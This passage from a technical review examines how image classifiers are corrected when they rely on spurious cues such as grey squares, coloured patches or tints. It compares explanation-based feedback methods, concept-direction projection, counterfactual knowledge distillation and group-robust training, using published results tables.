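M(d) is 1 if pixel d belongs to the cue and 0 otherwise. To find b(d), the researchers set negative values in the map to zero, scale the rest to run from 0 to 1, and compare each pixel's value with a threshold, such as the average over all maps in the test set. Pixels above the threshold get a 1 and the others get a 0. If five of the square's 16 pixels are above it, the score is 31%. A pixel barely above the threshold counts as much as one that decides the prediction.

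These are the scores for the digits. The paper abbreviates input gradients as "IG", which in most other papers stands for integrated gradients.

| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR-G | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| RBR | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| HINT | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
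| CE | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

RRR, which penalizes input gradients, scores 0.0% when measured with input gradients, but LIME still highlights 32.1% of the square. RRR-G, which penalizes Grad-CAM explanations, likewise scores best when measured with Grad-CAM. A developer who checked a corrected model only with the type of explanation used to correct it would overestimate how well the correction worked.

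It's less clear that LIME's 32.1% means the network still uses the square. The network was right on 98.8% of test images in which the shade was random, so the shade misled it on at most 1.2% of them. LIME may highlight part of any grey square, whether or not the network uses it. The scores of the network trained without squares would settle this, but Friedrich and colleagues don't report them.

A follow-up, *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023), added integrated gradients as a fourth check. The score by this method was 41.3% without correction and 0.0% with RRR. This is reassuring because integrated gradients should detect reliance on the cue even when the model's output is flat near the training images but not farther from them.

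The follow-up also combined the RRR, RRR-G and RBR penalties in one loss, which produced cleaner maps but not a better classifier. The score fell to 3.5% when measured with Grad-CAM but only to 27.9% with LIME, and accuracy on the digits was 98.3%, slightly lower than with RRR alone.

The score can also get worse, meaning higher, while accuracy improves. HINT raised accuracy on the digits by 17.7 points, but its Grad-CAM score rose from 38.7% to 46.8%. Friedrich and colleagues state that correction lowered the score for every method on every dataset, but five of their 54 scores rose.

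### Lower scores without higher accuracy

The medical photographs showed skin lesions from the ISIC19 collection, and the network had to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Some benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them. Friedrich and colleagues used a larger network, pretrained on ImageNet, and removed the pictures with patches from the main test set. No correction method improved on the uncorrected network's 88.4%.

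They also report accuracy on a second test set, which has the same malignant lesions but benign lesions with patches. The last column of the table is the difference between the accuracies on the two test sets.

| Training | Score by input gradients | Score by Grad-CAM | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on benign lesions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.2% | 35.2% | 88.4% | 93.0% | 4.6 |
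| RRR | 16.6% | 27.4% | 88.1% | 94.2% | 6.1 |
| RRR-G | 11.9% | 0.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 3.9 |
| RBR | 17.2% | 28.5% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 14.2 |
| CDEP | 25.5% | 5.4% | 87.9% | 92.3% | 4.4 |
| HINT | 31.1% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 92.8% | 5.1 |
| CE | 32.7% | 36.6% | 87.5% | 92.6% | 5.1 |

A lower wrong-reason score shows only that the maps changed where the training penalized them, as intended, not that the answers depend less on the patches. Friedrich and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the lower scores as proof that the corrections work even where accuracy stays the same.

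The last column comes closer to testing whether a network has stopped using the patches. The uncorrected network was more accurate when benign lesions had patches, as expected if it had learned that a patch means "benign". The difference may partly arise because the lesions with patches are easier to classify, but it should still be smaller for a network that has stopped using the patches. With RRR-G it shrank by only 0.7 points, although the network's Grad-CAM score had fallen almost to zero, and with RRR it grew.

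Friedrich and colleagues also suspected other cues in these pictures, such as the dark corners. If the network came to rely less on the patches and more on the corners, the score for the patches would fall and accuracy would stay the same. The score would not show this change because it measures only the marked region.

Neither test set contains a malignant lesion with a patch, the kind of picture on which this shortcut would do harm. In the tests by Ghitu and colleagues, RRR did raise worst-group accuracy on skin pictures with coloured patches. So the correction may have had a benefit on ISIC19 that these test images could not show.

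### Does it matter what the person marks?

Correcting a model with masks shows it where the cue is, but also adds a term to the loss or new images to the data. These additions could improve the model by themselves, for instance by reducing overfitting, so higher accuracy after correction doesn't prove that the person's knowledge helped. One can test this by repeating the training with masks that contain none of that knowledge, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo.

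Friedrich and colleagues did this with a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, which covered neither the square nor the digit. They also tried empty masks and masks that covered only half of the correct region. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in points, compared with no correction.

| Method | Digits, arbitrary mask | Digits, half mask | Digits, correct mask | Clothing, arbitrary mask | Clothing, correct mask |
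|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +18.4 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| CE | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +29.4 |

The gains from RRR and CE nearly vanish when the mask is in the wrong place, so the mask's location must account for most of the improvement. With CDEP, an arbitrary mask gained 17.8 points on the digits and the correct one gained 18.2, so its location made little difference. On clothing, an arbitrary mask still produced two-thirds of CDEP's gain.

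Without the control, CDEP's result on the digits would have looked like a successful use of human feedback. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP's reliability is in doubt, but they don't explain the effect. Empty masks raised its accuracy on the digits by only 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the gain seems to require a penalty on some region, but not on any particular one. CDEP needed an extremely large penalty weight (λ = one million) in these experiments, and a penalty that large may restrain the whole network. This would agree with Ghitu and colleagues' finding that weight decay affected accuracy on these digits more than the number of masks did.

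RBR has the opposite problem, since a person who marks the wrong thing could ruin the model. With arbitrary masks it sometimes did no better than guessing, and its results on the digits varied by 40 points between runs.

### Random regions in visual question answering

An earlier experiment with the same kind of control had a more sweeping result. In visual question answering, a model is asked a question about a photograph, but such models often answer from the question alone. For example, if the answer to most "What sport is this?" questions in the training data is "tennis", a model can do well by saying "tennis" without using the picture.

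Several methods are meant to prevent this by training the model to rely on the regions that people consider relevant. Two of them are the original HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR), which penalizes the model when an unimportant region counts more towards the right answer than an important one. Both improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the usual answers differ between training and test questions.

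*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with useless regions. One version used inverted human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important. Others used random scores, drawn either once or anew for each pass through the data.

| Regions marked as important | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
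|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those that people found relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those that people found irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human knowledge made no measurable difference to accuracy. The version using the human regions also got mostly the same questions right and wrong as each alternative, with an overlap of about 90%.

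Shrestha and colleagues think the added loss terms work by making the model fit its training data less well, which weakens everything it learned, including the habit of giving the usual answer. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, both methods reduced accuracy, from 64.4% to 61.3% with the human regions. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the training questions, besides its normal training. This method uses no regions, and it reached 48.9% on VQA-CPv2.

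Training on the regions that people had marked made the model rely slightly more on relevant regions, but its answers were no better. The region that most influenced the model was among the three most relevant ones for 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. Both figures were higher than after training on irrelevant or random regions.

This result doesn't directly apply to masks on a grey square. In visual question answering, the cue is in the wording of the question, but people marked the picture, so their marks never identified the cue as something to ignore. Both methods also mainly reward the model for using certain regions. RRR with a mask over the cue corrects the model more directly, and it passed the control on the digits and the clothing.

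Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such tests were unfair to these methods. The models receive a list of objects that another program has detected in the photograph, rather than the photograph itself, and that program makes mistakes. In experiments on GQA, another dataset of questions about pictures, only 30% of the training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them. If the program mislabels a cow as a rock, marking that region teaches the model to associate a rock with the answer "cow". Marks based on location alone also covered an average of 5.4 objects per question, only 2.6 of them relevant.

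Reich and Schultz corrected the object lists used for training, then tested the models on questions for which the detected objects were complete. This table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same network trained on the same lists without marks. All test questions come from a set whose usual answers differ from those in training. VisFIS combines several kinds of feedback on explanations, and AttAlign trains the model's attention weights to match the marks.

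| Method | Usual training, all questions | Corrected lists, marks by location | Corrected lists, marks by location and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| AttAlign | −0.9 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

*The last two columns include only questions with complete objects.*

More accurate marks added more than two points with VisFIS and AttAlign, which is evidence that the content of the feedback can matter. They added 0.7 points with HINT and 0.4 with SCR, the methods that Shrestha and colleagues tested. The reply therefore supports the general idea better than it supports those two methods. Marks by location are also far from random, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain would remain with useless marks. The corrected lists also relied on detailed annotations of every picture, which developers rarely have.

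### How many masks, and how late?

In most of these experiments, every training image had a mask, which is unrealistic for large collections. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) calls marking every skin picture pixel by pixel too expensive.

When Friedrich and colleagues gave the network masks for only random subsets of the digit and clothing images, RRR needed just a few dozen masks to overcome the square, while CE needed considerably more. This makes sense because RRR's penalty directly trains the network to ignore the marked region, while CE adds altered copies to 60,000 images that still contain the cue.

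The square was an ideal case, however, because it appeared in every training image and always looked much the same. If a cue appears in 1% of images, a person checking random images would have to look at about 3,000 to mark 30 examples, and would have to recognize the cue each time.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether correction works on a network that already relies on the cue. They trained the network without feedback for 50 passes through the data, then switched the correction on. Accuracy recovered with four of the methods, though with RRR it first dropped sharply, probably because the penalty was very large when it took effect. Accuracy did not recover with CDEP or RBR. The researchers attribute RBR's failure to the difficulty of setting the penalty weight.

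This result is encouraging for anyone who finds a shortcut after training, since retraining from scratch may cost too much. But the network had only two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the correction could change every weight while training continued on all the data.

### When people give the feedback

In the experiments on digits and clothing, a program marked the squares instead of a person. The same program had added the squares, so it could produce perfect masks. People get tired, misjudge pictures and form opinions about the model, and any of these could affect their corrections.

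The order of the examples may bias people's judgment of the system. In 2021, Nourani and colleagues reported that people who saw a system's successes first relied on it too much, while those who saw its errors first underestimated it. Unlike in explanatory interactive learning, though, their participants chose which examples to look at and couldn't correct the system.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested this in a setting closer to the correction loop. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box supposedly showing which part of the image a model had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. There was no real model, so the researchers could decide when the box would be wrong.

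In the first study, 359 people judged 40 images each, and the box was correct in 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. In the second study, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. The box was correct in 40%, 60% or 80% of the first session's images, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the model had been updated and gave all three groups the same second session.

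| | Errors mostly early | Errors evenly spread | Errors mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, share of the face covered | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| Study 1, agreement with wrong boxes on hard images | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| Study 1, rating of the model (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| Study 2, share of the face covered, second session | 78% | 78% | 78% |

*Agreement is the share of the model's box that the participant's box overlapped. For study 2, the columns stand for a model that was less accurate, equally accurate or more accurate before the update.*

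People who had seen many errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on hard images, which the researchers read as a small effect of first impressions. The effect did not appear in the second study, where participants may have started afresh because they thought the model was new. The gap in feedback accuracy between right and wrong boxes also changed with order, but only by a few points and not in a consistent direction. Given the sample sizes, order is unlikely to have a large effect on this task.

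The quality of the feedback may be a bigger problem than the order. In the first study, participants' final boxes covered 88% of the face on easy images but only 62% on hard ones. They covered 69% when the model's box had been wrong, and these are the cases where the model can learn from a correction. Based on the tests with half masks, RRR might tolerate such errors, while CE might lose much of its benefit. But a misplaced box also covers something it shouldn't, and half masks don't reproduce that error.

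Pesenti and colleagues had no model to correct, so they couldn't measure how these mistakes would affect one. The task was also easier in one respect than finding a shortcut, because participants were told to look for a face, and everyone knows what a face looks like. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people had to notice for themselves that a model relied on something odd, and most explanations did little to help them.

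### A vision-language model between the expert and the classifier

Doctors can describe what matters in an X-ray faster than they can mark hundreds of X-rays. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses a large vision-language model in a five-step procedure that turns one written description per class into masks for individual images.

1. Select the training images about which the classifier is most confident.
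2. Compute an attribution map for each, keep the positive values, and divide the image into clusters according to where these values are concentrated.
3. Give the vision-language model the image, the clusters, the correct label and the expert's description of the class. It describes what each cluster contains and whether that is relevant.
4. Have a language model turn each assessment into a yes or no. The rejected clusters together form the mask.
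5. Train the classifier further with the RRR loss, using these masks and ordinary training images.

The first step picks the images that the model classifies most confidently, whereas active learning usually picks the most uncertain ones. In knee X-rays with a planted "L" or "R" tag, 56% of the most confident images contained the tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and only 2% of the most uncertain ones.

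On the digits with grey squares, the automatic masks worked almost as well as perfect ones. In the knee X-rays, a harder test, the tag appeared on 50% of the healthy knees in the training set but on only 2.5% of the arthritic ones, while all four groups were the same size in the test set. With GPT-4o in both roles, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16 points over seven runs, and overall accuracy did not fall. Worst-group accuracy also improved on skin lesions with coloured bandages. This test set included malignant lesions with bandages, unlike the one Friedrich and colleagues used.

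The choice of vision-language model affected the results on the knee data. Verdict accuracy is the share of rejected clusters that contained part of the tag.

| Vision-language model | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

More accurate verdicts were associated with larger gains, so the content of the feedback probably matters here. But more than half of the clusters GPT-4o-mini rejected contained no tag, and using its verdicts still gave nearly half the gain of using GPT-5's. Its correct verdicts may have been enough to produce that gain, or further training with a penalty on almost any region may help. A test with masks made from randomly chosen clusters would distinguish the two explanations.

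The gain also depends on how the method divides the image. When Koebler and colleagues used a standard program that separates visible objects, verdict accuracy was again 87%, but the gain fell to 11 points because the program often put the tag and part of the knee in the same segment. A penalty on that segment also penalizes the classifier for using the knee.

In the skin pictures, the vision-language model rejected every cluster that didn't cover the lesion, whether or not it contained a bandage. This amounts to marking the right region and penalizing the rest, so it could remove cues that nobody has noticed, such as shadows or reflections. In the knee images, the model couldn't identify which parts of the joint indicate arthritis, so it rejected only the tag. The method therefore protects least against unknown cues when the expert's knowledge is hardest to put into words. Koebler and colleagues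 acknowledge that some experts recognize patterns by intuition and may struggle to describe them.

They also asked 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical images to judge the results. The participants agreed with the choice of irrelevant clusters in 88% of cases and with the written reasoning in 87%. In 86% of cases, they thought the classifier's attribution maps matched their expectations better after correction. The maps weren't made with the input gradients that RRR penalizes, so the improvement isn't confined to the explanation used in training. But the participants weren't doctors, and checking verdicts about tags and bandages doesn't require medical knowledge. Whether a radiologist's description would lead to good verdicts about a less obvious cue remains untested.

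## Correcting a model through concepts and counterfactual images

Floodlights can tint a whole photograph yellow. If most pictures labelled "game" show evening matches, a model can learn to detect the tint instead of the players. As with blur, a feedback mask can't correct this, because a mask covering the tint would cover the players too.

Other cues are properties of the object the model should examine. Pathologists tell growing ovarian follicles from early ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, but a mask over the follicle would hide the cells too. In the blond-hair data, a mask over the signs of gender would have to cover much of the face and some of the hair.

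In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tested RRR, which penalizes input gradients, on two cues that cover the whole image. They brightened the hand X-rays of one class and hid a barely visible message in the pixel values of one class of skin photographs. Judging by the heat maps, RRR tended to fail on both, and the corrected networks focused on arbitrary features. RRR did reduce the importance of a timestamp and of shirt collars, which have a definite location.

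### Finding the direction of a cue

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, which mark a point in a vector space. A **concept direction** is a direction in that space along which a concept becomes more present. A yellow cast changes thousands of pixels, but in an inner layer it may shift the activations of every image in roughly the same direction.

To find that direction, a researcher needs some images with the cue and some without it. A yes or no for each image is enough, with no need to mark where the cue is. The direction is the difference between two averages:

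v = (mean activation with the cue) − (mean activation without the cue)

The researcher then scales v to length 1. Dreyer and colleagues write the formula as a correlation between activations and yes-or-no labels, which gives the same direction.

Suppose an inner layer produces two numbers per image. The first is 2 if there are players and 0 if not, and the second is 5 under floodlights and 1 in daylight. The later layers add the two and classify the image as a game if the sum is above 2. An empty stadium under floodlights scores 5, so the model misclassifies it as a game. Among pictures of games, the average is (2, 5) under floodlights and (2, 1) in daylight. The difference is (0, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0, 1), which is exactly the direction in which floodlights change the layer's output.

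Delzer and Bender point out that all the images used to calculate the direction should come from one class. If the cast matches the label in 98% of images and the researcher pools both classes, nearly all the images with the cast show games. The difference between the averages is then (1.92, 4), and the direction becomes (0.43, 0.90), which mixes the players with the cast.

Researchers have usually computed the direction differently, by training a linear classifier to separate images with the cue from those without it and taking the classifier's weights. But the direction that best separates two groups doesn't always point from one to the other. Suppose a cue raises one activation by 1, and the same random noise affects that activation and a second one. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1), although the cue's effect is (1,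 0). Removing (1, −1) would leave half the cue's effect on the first activation and add an equal effect to the second.

Dreyer and colleagues measured this error by adding a cue to images and comparing the actual change in activations with the computed direction. In the VGG-16 network, the difference of averages had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, while the classifier-based directions stayed below 0.6. The error wasn't visible in the heat maps, which highlighted the added cue about equally well for all the directions.

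### Projecting the cue out or penalizing its use

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders and colleagues introduced P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation), which inserts a step between two layers of the trained network. The step replaces each image's activation a with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

where z is the average activation of images without the cue. This gives every image the same amount of the cue, namely the average for images that lack it. In the floodlight example, the second number becomes 1 for every image. The empty stadium now scores 1 instead of 5, and the model classifies all four kinds of picture correctly without any retraining. In practice, the later layers may need some.

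RR-ClArC (right-reason ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues developed, leaves the activations alone and retrains the later layers with an added penalty:

L = L_pred + λ × (∇ₐ f(a) · v)²

Here f(a) is the output that the later layers compute from a, so the expression in brackets measures how much the output changes when a moves slightly along v. The penalty applies the idea behind RRR to a direction in an inner layer instead of to marked pixels. The developer must freeze the layers up to that layer, because otherwise training could move the cue to another direction that the penalty doesn't cover.

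RR-ClArC's penalty can also apply only to the scores of selected classes, so the model can still use the feature for classes where it is legitimate, whereas P-ClArC removes the direction for all classes. But RR-ClArC shares a weakness with RRR, since the later layers could become flat around the training images while still relying on the cue.

### When the direction carries useful information

P-ClArC changes every image, including those without the cue. If it used the mixed direction (0.43, 0.90) from the pooled data, the difference in score between a daylight scene with a game and one without would shrink from 2 to 0.85, although neither picture has a yellow cast.

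Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues showed in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) that the harm can be much worse in a real network. They generated pictures of two kinds of bird, added a green box to a third of the training pictures of the first kind, and labelled those pictures as the second kind. A ResNet-18 network learned to classify a bird as the second kind whenever it detected a box. But pictures of the second kind lay far along the box's direction even without a box, so removing the direction made them look like the first kind to the network. Accuracy on pictures without a box fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. The F1 score reported for these pictures is the same as a network would get by classifying every bird as the first kind.

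A direction can also be a cue for one class and an intended feature for another. A model may recognize horses by the striped bars of the hurdles they jump, but removing stripes would make it harder for the model to tell zebras from horses.

Bareeva and colleagues therefore apply the projection only under certain conditions, such as when a separate detector finds the cue in the image or when the model predicts a class associated with it. They call this reactive ClArC, or R-ClArC. With the detector, the ResNet-18 scored 97.6% on birds without a box, and its accuracy on birds with a box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%. The condition also kept two other networks at least 95% accurate on pictures without a box, but it did not remove their shortcut, and they got only 3.0% of pictures with a box right, fewer than before the correction.

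The researchers also tested on skin photographs, some with natural cues such as plasters and light reflections. In one version of the test set, they added a reflection to every photograph.

| Network | Test photographs | No correction | P-ClArC | P-ClArC only where a detector finds the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Without cues | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Reflection added | 50.1% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
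| VGG-16 | Without cues | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| VGG-16 | Reflection added | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Without cues | 85.3% | 51.5% | 83.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection added | 57.9% | 51.7% | 59.8% |

The conditional version does almost no harm on clean photographs, but it also helps little on those with reflections. With VGG-16, it gained fewer than eight points on photographs with reflections, while correcting every image gained 37. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such small gains to detectors that miss the cue.

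The problem grows with the number of cues. In another experiment with birds, removing ten directions at once reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%. With the detector condition, accuracy stayed at 92.6%.

### Teaching with counterfactual images

All the ClArC methods require someone to know the cue and label the images that contain it. A **counterfactual image**, one changed just enough to alter the model's prediction, can reveal a cue that nobody has identified.

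Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, used counterfactual images to discover the size cue in follicles. Heat maps had shown that a model wasn't using the layers of cells as expected, but not what it used instead. To turn an early follicle into a "growing" one, the program that generated the counterfactuals enlarged it without adding cells. The two kinds of explanation aren't quite comparable, because the heat maps explained an object detector and the counterfactuals explained a separate classifier trained on cropped images.

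Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) turns such images into corrections.

1. **Generate.** For each image, search for a similar one that the model assigns to the other class.
2. **Judge.** Show both images to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
3. **Add.** If it hasn't, the new image is a false counterfactual. Add it to the training data with the original label.
4. **Retrain.** Train the model on the enlarged dataset, and repeat the procedure if necessary.

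Suppose the model that relies on the yellow cast receives a picture of a floodlit football match, and the program searches for a version that the model classifies as "no game". Removing the cast is enough to change the classification. The players are still there, so the teacher rejects the change, and the edited picture enters the training data as a game without the cast. If the program had removed the players instead, the teacher would have accepted the change as a true counterfactual. The 2023 version of CFKD also added true counterfactuals to the training data, with their new label. Later versions discard them because they mostly enlarge groups that are already large.

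This resembles the altered copies that Teso and Kersting used, but nobody has to mark the region to alter. The program finds whatever change affects the model's answer, including changes in colour or size.

Generating the images is the difficult part, because a program that changes pixels freely usually finds faint noise that fools the model without changing anything a person can see. CFKD therefore searches using a generative model trained on the same kind of images, which keeps the result realistic. The 2023 version also kept changing each image until the classifier was 80% confident in the new class, since training on images right on the boundary between classes would hardly move that boundary. SCE, the program used in the later studies, makes several counterfactuals per image and blocks changes it has already used, so that each can reveal a different feature.

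CFKD can work even if no training image breaks the correlation, because it creates the missing images. If every game is floodlit and every other scene is in daylight, reweighting can't help, because there are no exceptions to give more weight. The ClArC methods fail too, because no class has images both with and without the cast. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) found that CFKD still worked under a perfect correlation in two datasets, where the cues were background brightness and the opacity of a watermark. Both are easy to change without affecting anything else. A generative model might have more trouble producing a blond man if it had never seen one.

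Developers using CFKD decide when to stop correcting the model by measuring **feedback accuracy**, the share of counterfactuals from validation images that the teacher accepts. They don't rely on ordinary validation accuracy because it would favour a model that uses the shortcut. Feedback accuracy approaches 100% as the model learns to change its answer only when the teacher would.

### Two methods that use group labels

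Two established correction methods don't use explanations but need to know which group each image belongs to. Sagawa and colleagues introduced Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) in their paper on Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, whereas Group DRO aims to minimize the largest average loss of any group:

minimize max over g of L(g)

In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. But large networks can memorize a small group, after which its loss is close to zero and extra weight has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore use strong weight decay and stop training early. They also add C/√n(g) to each group's loss, where n(g) is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 to the loss of a group of eight images and 0.05 to that of a group of 392,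 which raises the small group's weight relative to the large one's.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2023, retrains only the network's last layer, using the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the intended feature and that the last layer gives it too little weight. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT in much the same way after finding its shortcuts with UNMASK.

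### Nine tests with few exceptions to learn from

In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on the same five tasks they used to test SpRAy. Four of the datasets came in two versions, each with 800 images for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of images, which left two small groups. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between images with and without the cue, while 98% of the other class lacked it, which left one small group. Each small group had eight training images and two validation images. They used the follicle dataset unchanged, with 1,507 images and a weaker correlation.

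All the methods started from the same ResNet-18 networks, trained from random weights. The table gives average group accuracy in percent on separate test images. Every method except CFKD received correct labels for the cue.

| Dataset and cue | No correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
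| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling (watermark), symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond (gender), symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17 (colour cast by hospital), symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
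| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles (size) | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine cases and gained 19.4 points on average, compared with 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for Group DRO and 4.2 for DFR. Its lead over DFR on follicles is too small to mean much with a test set of only about 150 images.

CFKD's advantage is smaller in the worst group, where it had the highest accuracy in four cases. On symmetric Squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%, so the correction came close to removing the shortcut. On symmetric Smiling, worst-group accuracy reached only 51.2% after correction.

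CFKD clearly failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%, so the shortcut was correctable. Delzer and Bender saw nothing obviously wrong with the counterfactual images, but it takes a pathologist to judge whether slightly altered tissue still looks cancerous. Trying other settings didn't solve the problem.

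The choice of image generator may be part of the explanation. On symmetric Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three other programs for generating counterfactuals. Average group accuracy was 78.7% with SCE, 55.3% without correction, and 48.4%, 50.8% and 55.3% with the three replacements. CFKD's success on this kind of image therefore depends heavily on the generator, whose output is hard for a non-expert to check.

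The conditions were also unusually hard for DFR. Its developers recommend retraining on images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender gave all methods the same scarce data, so DFR had to reuse 32 training images in most cases. The networks usually classified these perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from. On follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR gained ten points. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because developers normally use it to train a network from the start, not to correct a finished one.

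In most real projects, nobody has correct labels for the cue. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's labels instead, they had to drop four of the nine cases because the labels were too poor. In the other five, RR-ClArC's performance dropped the most. Its score on symmetric Smiling fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, and its score on follicles was 68.8%, worse than with no correction. CFKD's results didn't change because it doesn't need these labels.

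### Choosing a model with two validation images

The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers chose the final models. For every method except CFKD, they picked the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a small group, each of those images changes the average by 12.5 points.

A bad model can easily pass such a test by chance. A corrected network that classifies only 30% of a small group correctly still has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender tried 13 positions in the network, two classes for computing the direction and two ways of computing it, which gives at least 52 combinations. If all of them were this bad and their results were independent, about five would be expected to get both images right.

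The choice did go wrong in practice. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC scored best on the validation images when applied near the start of the network, but best on the test images when applied at a middle layer. On symmetric Smiling, one of RR-ClArC's 20 top candidates with SpRAy's labels would have done about as well as the best model with correct labels, but a different candidate had the best validation score. The directions computed from imperfect labels were evidently good enough, and the mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice.

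CFKD avoids this problem because it uses feedback accuracy, which is based on the teacher's verdicts on hundreds of counterfactuals. Some of its lead may therefore come from better model selection rather than better correction. The other methods might perform closer to CFKD if they had 50 validation images per group.

### A model in place of the teacher

In the comparison, the teacher was an oracle instead of a person. The oracle was a second network trained on a balanced version of the dataset, in which the cue didn't predict the label, so it contained information that the other methods never received. Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that anyone who had such data should simply train the model on it. The scores are best read as an estimate of what CFKD could achieve with a very reliable human teacher.

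Human feedback has been tested much less. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues report that a person's judgments also improved a network on Squares, though less than the oracle's did. The person only had to judge whether a small square had become brighter or darker, and the correlation was weaker than in the main comparison. Four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images would require 4,000 judgments, or about five and a half hours at five seconds each. Labelling a known cue in 1,000 images would be quicker, so the extra work is worthwhile mainly when nobody knows the cue.

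The same paper tests whether the teacher's knowledge matters. A teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the network to chance accuracy. This shows that bad feedback is harmful, but random verdicts are a poor control because they put wrong labels into the training data. A better control is to add images altered by the same generative model without any feedback. This raised accuracy by 3.8 points on symmetric Squares and 11.8 on symmetric Smiling, compared with 43.4 and 28.3 for CFKD, and didn't improve it on the other three datasets. More varied images alone therefore explain only a minor part of the improvement.

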